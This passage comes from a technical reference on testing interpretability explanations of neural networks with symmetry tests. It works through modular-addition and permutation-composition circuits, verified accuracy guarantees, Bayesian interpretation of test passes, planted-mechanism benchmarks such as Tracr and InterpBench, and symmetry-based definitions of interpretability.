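Both rows contain the same values in a different order, and both peak at 3. The scores depend only on a + b − c, so replacing a with a + k and b with b − k leaves every score unchanged. An explanation that used the wrong frequency or both frequencies would pass this symmetry test. The two frequencies together give 3 a score of 2 and every other answer −0.5.

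The symmetry greatly narrows the possibilities. With five values each for a, b and c, a table of all the network's scores has 125 entries. If the scores stay the same under the shift, only 25 of these can differ, one for each combination of sum and candidate answer. A second rule, that adding k to a alone moves all the scores along by k candidate answers, reduces the 25 to five, one for each value of a + b − c. But any five numbers satisfy both rules, and the network answers correctly as long as the largest is the score for a + b − c = 0.

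The task also gives no reason to prefer one frequency over another. Doubling every number modulo 5 turns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 into 0, 2, 4, 1, 3. This relabelling preserves addition, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), but it turns frequency 1 into frequency 2. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) uses relabellings of this kind to compare neurons of different frequencies. Contrast-consistent search was similarly underdetermined, because many features besides truth satisfied its negation rule.

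A tester can still find the frequency by other means. In this example, the tester only needs to see which wrong answers score highest. In larger networks, Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies in the weights and confirmed the finding by removing those frequencies.

### Clocks and pizzas

The same shift can rule out some explanations. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described a second way to add numbers on a circle. They call the procedure above the Clock. The alternative, the Pizza, takes the midpoint of the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies close to the centre when the points are nearly opposite, which weakens the scores:

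score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

With p = 5 and frequency 1, the Pizza gives the correct answer 3 a score of 1 for 4 + 4, 0.81 for 1 + 2, and 0.31 for 0 + 3. The Clock gives it 1 every time. Both procedures return the right answer, so a tester who recorded just the answers would miss that only the Clock's scores are invariant to the shift.

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers trained to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed at a constant. Attention is the step in which a transformer combines information from different positions. Their measure, distance irrelevance, is near 0 when the correct answer's score depends only on the difference between the two inputs, a − b, and higher when it depends on other things. It was 0.85 with ordinary attention and 0.17 with constant attention. When they kept a single circle in the constant-attention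 network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different mechanisms. They grouped neurons by frequency in hundreds of trained networks and examined a published example of each kind from Zhong and colleagues. In both kinds, the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention formed a filled disc, as they would if the network added two points on a circle. The Clock would have produced a ring. Neurons in both kinds were also most active when a and b were close, which was supposed to distinguish the Pizza from the Clock.

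They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. If they are right, the shift revealed a real difference between the two networks' scores, but the difference did not come from two separate ways of adding.

### Matrices or cosets

Composing permutations is a harder task. There are 120 ways to rearrange five items, and the network must output the rearrangement that results from doing b and then a, written ab. Unlike in addition, the order matters. Two groups of researchers studied the same kind of network on this task and gave different explanations of how it works.

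Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, based their account on matrix representations, which assign a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their composition. (This is different from a network's representation of its input.) For example, each permutation of five items has a 5 × 5 matrix that applies the same reordering to a list of five numbers. Mathematicians break such representations into smaller ones that can't be broken down further, called irreducible representations. For modular addition, these include a set of 2 × 2 rotation matrices for each frequency, so the Fourier account is a special case of this one.

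In their account, the network looks up matrices for a and b and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for abc⁻¹, where c⁻¹ undoes c. With the 5 × 5 matrices, the trace is the number of items that ab and c send to the same place. The correct answer scores 5 and any other scores at most 3, because permutations that agree on four items must also agree on the fifth.

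Their main network used two irreducible representations. One consists of 4 × 4 matrices, which lower all of these scores by 1. The other records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. Together, the two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the 4 × 4 matrix for ab raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

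In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed that the network sorts permutations into cosets. The permutations that leave item 5 in place form a subgroup, which is a smaller group inside the full one. Composing each of them with the same permutation gives a coset, such as the 24 permutations that send item 5 to place 1. Item 5 has five possible destinations, so the 120 permutations divide into five cosets of equal size.

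A neuron can test whether ab sends item 5 to place 1. Suppose b sends item 5 to place m, and a moves whatever is in place n to place 1. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places, then subtracts the value for m from the value for n. The difference is zero only if m = n, which means that ab sends item 5 to place 1. ReLU sets negative differences to zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed covers the cases the first misses. Enough such neurons, for different items and places, identify the permutation.

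Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five items and 100 on permutations of six. The inputs to the vast majority of neurons were almost constant within the cosets of some subgroup. Removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-item networks. The researchers also altered the networks to test predictions of the coset account. Reversing the sign of one input reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%, since values that cancelled before still cancel. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps the information in negative sums, lowered the loss.

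They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case of the even-odd rule. Chughtai and colleagues had recovered the matrices for ab from the activations almost exactly, but reading out a product doesn't show how the network computed it.

The network's scores could not settle the dispute, because the two accounts describe different calculations that can produce the same scores. For example, the permutations ab and c both belong to the coset "sends item 5 to place 1" if both send item 5 to place 1. The number of such cosets they share is therefore the number of items they send to the same place, which is also the trace of the 5 × 5 matrix. Stander and colleagues make the same point more generally. The shared scores also respect every symmetry of the task. These symmetries reduce a table of 120³, or 1,728,000, scores to 120 independent numbers, but the two accounts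 can agree on all 120.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, compared explanations by whether they could help prove that a network is accurate. They wrote programs that take a network's weights and an explanation, and return an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. Each program works in four steps:

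1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, find the margin by which the idealised network scores the correct answer above the best wrong one.
3. Calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit.

If the idealised margin is 5 and the real scores can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must be right. If they could reduce it by 6, the program can't count that pair, even if the network answers it correctly. A false explanation can therefore lower the guaranteed accuracy but can't raise it above the true accuracy.

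Testing all 14,400 pairs directly would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, so a useful explanation also has to save time. The symmetry saves time because, in the idealised network that Wu and colleagues built from their explanation, changing a or b only rearranges the scores. The margin is therefore the same for every pair, and the program needs to calculate it only once.

Their explanation combines the two earlier ones. They found that the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors among themselves. For the 4 × 4 matrices, the smallest such set has five evenly spaced vectors, which change places just as the five items do. The permutations that leave one of these vectors in place form a subgroup, which explains the cosets. Each neuron's inputs also come from a single irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found.

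The earlier coset account specifies which permutations a neuron maps to the same value, but not what that value should be. The earlier matrix account restricts the values but doesn't explain how ReLU produces the matrix product.

The new account also explains why the networks studied by Chughtai and colleagues learned one set of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. The smallest set of vectors has 5 members for the first and 10 for the second. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the first takes at least 25 neurons and the second at least 100.

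Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five items. Direct testing took 2.20 seconds per network and gave a mean accuracy of 100%. The program based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed a lower bound on accuracy that averaged 50.4%. The program based on cosets guaranteed a lower bound of only 0% for every network, and the matrix account alone gave no useful guarantee either.

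The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and zero for about half. The program had exposed gaps in Wu and colleagues' explanation. When they inspected the networks, they found that 45 departed from it, for example because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The mean guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%.

A high guarantee supports an explanation more strongly than a guarantee of zero counts against it. All the networks showed the coset pattern, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have built unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions into their coset program. The evidence therefore suggests that the coset account was incomplete rather than false.

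Stander and colleagues' experiments have the opposite weakness, in that they could have refuted the coset account, but their results did little to support it. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has only trivial subgroups, so the coset account can't apply. The results still went in the same direction: reversing one sign ruined the network, reversing both did no harm, and taking the absolute value improved it.

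### A broader account, and the role of chance

McCracken and colleagues try to extend the coset idea to prime moduli. They define an approximate coset as a set of numbers that are close together on the circle after relabelling, and prove that idealised first-layer neurons are active only on such sets. This lets them treat the Clock, the Pizza and exact cosets as versions of one general procedure. Because the procedure leaves the details of each calculation open, it fits more networks but describes each one in less detail. They use it to predict that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and trained networks with prime and non-prime moduli followed this closely.

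Recent theory also supports part of the account by Wu and colleagues. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, studied a two-layer network that squares its neurons' inputs instead of applying ReLU. They proved that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, which the neuron uses in an especially simple form, described by two vectors instead of a full matrix of coefficients. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), which studies longer sequences of group elements, derives the same form and describes it as essentially equivalent to the main claim by Wu and colleagues. But the theorem by He, Wang and colleagues doesn't show that these vectors belong to a small set that the representation's matrices rearrange, which is the property that produces the cosets.

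For groups in which order doesn't matter, He and colleagues also proved how each neuron gets its frequency. A neuron almost always ends up with the frequency that is strongest in its random starting weights, and under their assumptions every frequency is equally likely to be the result. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) compares this process to a lottery. In the example with p = 5, each neuron would have an even chance of getting frequency 1 or 2. The tester can't determine the outcome from the task's symmetry and has to look at the trained weights.

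## What a pass or a failure shows

If a probe detects the horse in a photograph but not in its mirror image, the probe may be at fault. But the flip may also have altered something that matters, the network may treat the two pictures differently, or the layer may encode the flipped horse in another way. A tester can separate these causes by checking the transformation, the model, the layer and the probe, in that order, because a problem at any step could also explain failures at the later ones.

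| Check | What to do | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Ask people who see only the changed inputs whether the concept still applies. Try a similar edit that should have no effect, such as cutting out the horse and pasting it back in place. | If people disagree or the harmless edit also causes a failure, the test was invalid. |
| Model | Compare the model's logits for the original and changed inputs. | If they differ, the model doesn't respect the symmetry, and a faithful explanation may have to change. |
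| Layer | Train a new probe on activations from changed inputs and test it on others. | If it fails too, the layer doesn't hold the concept in a form this kind of probe can read. If it works, the original probe missed something that was there. |
| Method | Run the method twice on one input, then vary its baseline, threshold, random seed or training examples. | If the failure disappears, one of these choices caused it. If it remains, the method is probably unsuitable for this model. |

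*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) shows how such checks can locate a fault. The researchers made copies of a picture of a handwritten digit, each redder than the last, and asked two vision-language models, Moondream2 and Qwen2, which of two copies, A or B, was redder. Swapping the pictures should swap the answer, but sometimes it did not. The researchers had set the amount of red themselves, so the transformation was not the cause.

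They then examined Moondream2's image encoder. They matched each test picture to the reference picture with the most similar activations and ranked the test pictures by the known redness of their matches. The ranking was perfect, so the fault probably arises later, when the model turns the encoded image into an answer. The reference pictures supplied the order, so the encoder only had to place similar shades close together. Even so, a probe for redness on this encoder could be right when the model's answer is wrong.

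### Repeating a test on equally accurate models

Running the same test on several models can help separate a fault in the method from a quirk of one model. Spieker and colleagues did this in the metamorphic tests described earlier, using 16 house-price models and 27 wine models of similar accuracy.

One of the relations covers pairs of models whose explanations give the highest score to the same column. Changing that column should move both models' predictions in the same direction. The relation failed for only 1 to 2% of the house-price pairs and 14% of the wine pairs.

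Another relation covers pairs of models whose explanations rank different columns first. Each model should be more sensitive to the column that its own explanation ranks first. Where there were enough such pairs to measure, 66 to 76% violated the relation. If the two comparisons in each pair were coin flips, 75% of pairs would violate it, so the differing explanations were almost no guide to how the models differed. Spieker and colleagues suggest that such differences often come from the explainer.

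Agreement can also mislead. LIME chose the same top column for nearly all the wine models, which could mean that this column dominates or that LIME fails to detect differences between models. The house-price models also varied less than one might expect from 16 models, since they all came from one family of methods.

The tester could train several equally accurate networks and apply the same flips to their inputs. If a method fails on all of them, the method or the flip is more likely to be the cause. If it fails on only a few, the tester should first check whether those networks respect the flip.

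### How much a pass should change one's mind

A pass is strong evidence for an explanation only if a wrong explanation would probably have failed. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a probe for "horse" is equally likely to detect horses or the fields behind them. A horse probe passes a mirror flip 95% of the time, and a background probe passes it 90% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the probe detects horses is

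(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.51.

The pass has raised the tester's confidence from 50% to 51%. Now suppose the tester replaces the background instead, and a horse probe passes 80% of the time while a background probe passes 20% of the time.

| Transformation | Horse probe passes | Background probe passes | Probability of a horse probe after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
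| Mirror flip | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| New background | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

The horse probe passes the background test less often than the flip test, but a pass on the background test is much stronger evidence. It would take 26 independent passes on tests as weak as the flip to match one background pass, and repeated flips would not be independent. Failing the flip test is more informative than passing it, provided the tester has ruled out the other causes of failure.

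The tester should therefore choose a transformation that would make the probe fail if the rival explanation were true, and a second one that should change the answer. The second is needed because there is a third possibility: the probe might answer "horse" to any edited picture because editing raises its output. Such a probe always passes the background test. If all three kinds of probe are equally likely at first, a pass on that test raises the probability of a horse probe only from 33% to 40%.

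The tester then removes the horse from the original field and fills the gap with grass, so the correct answer is "no horse". Suppose horse probes pass this test 80% of the time, background probes pass 20% of the time, and probes misled by editing never pass. If the results of the two tests are independent for each kind of probe, passing both raises the probability that the probe is a horse probe to 94%.

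That figure accounts only for the explanations on the list. A probe for "large animal" would also pass both tests, though replacing the horse with a cow would distinguish it from a horse probe. The figure also depends on the starting odds. If only one probe in ten detected horses and the rest detected backgrounds, a pass on the background test would raise the probability that a probe detects horses to just 31%.

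Testers can measure some of these rates. They could find how often a background probe passes by testing the false-positive probes that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained without any pictures of the concept. Measuring the rate for a faithful probe is harder, because the tester needs a network in which the correct explanation is already known.

### Models with a planted mechanism

Researchers can obtain such a network by building the mechanism themselves. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) translates short, readable programs directly into the weights of a transformer. One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The resulting network holds 14 numbers at each position. Twelve encode the input, one records whether the current token is "x", and one holds the fraction. A tester would know which number a probe for "this token is x" should read, and would know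 that replacing an "a" with a "c" shouldn't change that number.

Most of the weights in a Tracr network are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions. Trained networks are much less tidy, so *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trains networks to follow a known program. It assigns each step of the program to a component of the network, then runs both on one input, replacing the value at one step in each with its value from a different input. The training penalises the network if its output differs from the program's. It also penalises any change in the network's output when a component with no assigned step has its value replaced in the same way.

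The result is 86 small transformers with weights that look more like those of ordinary networks. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task. ACDC, which intervenes on the network, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which relies on gradients. Earlier comparisons, based on circuits found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two. But the 16 networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because of how the researchers trained them, so the ranking may not hold for ordinary networks.

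These transformers have too few features for a useful test of SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, without a network. Some features occur together, and some can be active only when a more general one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The best SAE design reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting features, compared with 0.974 for probes trained with labels. The SAEs had room for only a quarter of the features, which probably explains some of the gap.

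Known features also revealed a failure that reconstruction scores would not have shown. The matching pursuit SAE, a design that chooses its active features one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the known features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse.

| Test | What the tester knows in advance | Realism | Cost |
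|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry test | How the correct answer should change | Uses the real model | Extra runs of the model, plus checks on the transformation |
| Tracr | The whole mechanism | Low, with mostly zero weights | Writing a program, with no training |
| InterpBench | Which component carries out each step | Moderate, but the networks are tiny and perform one task each | About 1 to 8 hours of training per network on one GPU |
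| SynthSAEBench | Every feature and when it is active | Artificial activations with no network behind them | 15 to 20 minutes of training per SAE on one high-end GPU |

The more researchers control what a network learns, the less it generally resembles the networks people want to explain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so nobody knows the right settings for artificial data. A method may therefore succeed on a planted mechanism and still fail on a real model, though failing on the planted mechanism does show a serious problem with the method.

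Planted features can also be used to check whether a test's scores are reliable. Chanin compared common SAE scores with the true recovery of known features. One score, which measures how well removing SAE features corrects a biased probe, became negatively correlated with true recovery when the test removed many features. Symmetry scores could be checked in the same way. The tester would hold one planted feature fixed, vary the others to mimic a change of background, and record how often the matching SAE feature stayed active. Switching the planted feature off would then serve as the answer-changing test. Paraphrase tests can't be checked this way because artificial features have no wording.

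### What causal intervention adds

A probe that passes every test in the horse example may still read information that the network never uses. As with the fitted rotation matrices, the tester can check this by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes accordingly.

InterpBench's replacement step, called an interchange intervention, works well with a symmetry test. The tester runs the network on an image of a beach without a horse, but replaces the part of the activations that the probe reads with the same part from a run on that beach with a horse added. If the network uses this information, its output should move towards "horse". Copying the same part from a mirror image of the empty beach should make little difference.

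The intervention doesn't show what the probe detects. Networks often rely on backgrounds, so adding the activations for "grass" might also make "horse" more likely. Changes to the input help identify what a direction represents, and interventions show whether the network uses it.

Interventions need controls too, since one of the partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues built edited facts as well as a fully trained one did. Results also depend on the kind of intervention. In the InterpBench networks, Gupta and colleagues found that setting components outside the planted circuit to their average values had no effect, but setting some of them to zero did. They note that the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely accurate, although researchers already consider zeroing activations unreliable.

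Testing only the parts named in an explanation can miss the rest of the mechanism. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks without the penalty on unassigned components, the assigned components responded correctly to replacements, but others still influenced the output. Testers should also intervene on the parts an explanation leaves out. The accuracy guarantees for group-operation networks are stricter still, because they limit the effect of everything the explanation omits. So far, they exist only for very small networks.

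### Could symmetries define interpretability?

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, want symmetry to do much more than test explanations. They argue that existing definitions of interpretability give researchers nothing to test, and propose that a model is interpretable to a particular user if it has four symmetries:

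- Inference equivariance means that the user can predict the model's output. Translating the input into the user's terms and predicting from there gives the same result as running the model and translating its output.
- Information invariance means that a much smaller summary of the input keeps everything relevant to the answer.
- Concept-closure invariance means that the model's concepts apply to the same things as the user's, just as "noir" applies to the same things as "black".
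- Structural invariance means that the model belongs to a class the user can reason about, such as linear models.

None of the paper's four symmetries starts from a change to the input with a known effect on the correct answer. Inference equivariance resembles the rule f(gx) = g′f(x), but it involves two functions, the model and the user's mental picture of it, and the transformation translates between their vocabularies. Checking it directly would mean trying every input, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels. The other three symmetries are meant to make this check manageable. The paper contains no experiments.

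*The Standard Interpretable Model*, its follow-up, comes closer to the tests in this reference. Two of its three symmetries concern changes to the input. If the user judges that a change increases a concept, the model's score for that concept must rise, so enlarging an apple should raise its score for "size". If a change affects none of the concepts, the model's output must stay the same, so a new background shouldn't change the output "apple". The remaining symmetry again restricts the model to functions that the user can follow.

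The requirement on the output concerns changes that preserve the listed concepts, whereas an ordinary symmetry test uses changes that preserve the correct answer. If texture helps to identify apples but isn't on the list, a model that uses texture violates the requirement even when its answer is correct. The requirement therefore tests whether the model is interpretable, not whether an explanation of it is faithful, so even a perfectly accurate explanation of an opaque model would not help that model pass. The follow-up can therefore list probes, SAEs and circuit analysis as failing, on the grounds that the models they analyse remain free to use any information.

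The claim that interpretability must be defined by symmetries is also hard to refute because, as the follow-up points out, invariances can describe any family of functions. For example, averaging a linear function's values at c + δ and c − δ gives its value at c, while averaging the values of c² at those points gives c² + δ². One can invent such a rule for any class of functions by defining a transformation that leaves the class's members alone and replaces every other function with one particular member. The functions it leaves unchanged are then exactly that class. Writing a requirement as a symmetry may make it easier to measure, but doesn't show that it is the right requirement. The change from four symmetries to three suggests that the list is unsettled, and the follow-up leaves open whether more are needed.

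The experiments by Barbiero and colleagues are more useful than their definition. They tested whether the directions that affect a model's output lie within those that affect its concepts, with scores from 0 (fully) to 1 (not at all). Written reasoning from Qwen2.5 scored above 0.8, which they take as evidence that the model's next-token predictions were largely independent of the reasoning. Steerling-8B, a language model built around named concepts, scored below 0.1 with its 500 most active concepts. A comparison with 500 random directions would make this result easier to interpret, because enough directions will cover most of the space regardless of what they mean.

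Another experiment used small language models trained on children's stories with 623 concepts. A model that could use only the concepts had a perplexity more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding an unrestricted second path to carry information the concepts missed closed most of the gap, but cut the average effect of changing a concept to about a third. Keeping this path from interfering with the concepts during training preserved about two-thirds of the effect.

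Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design, but their evidence is weaker than it sounds. With the second path on, the output can change even when every concept stays the same, which breaks the symmetry as they state it. With the path off, perplexity returns to roughly the level of the model that uses only concepts.

The experiments with redder digits help answer the earlier objection that nobody has linked a broken symmetry to a concrete failure. Researchers use such models to label concepts automatically, and inconsistent answers would produce bad labels. But Crabbé and van der Schaar's more modest view of symmetry, as one aspect of robustness among several, still fits the evidence better. To find out whether the small language models used their concepts, Barbiero and colleagues had to change the concepts and measure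 the effect on the output.
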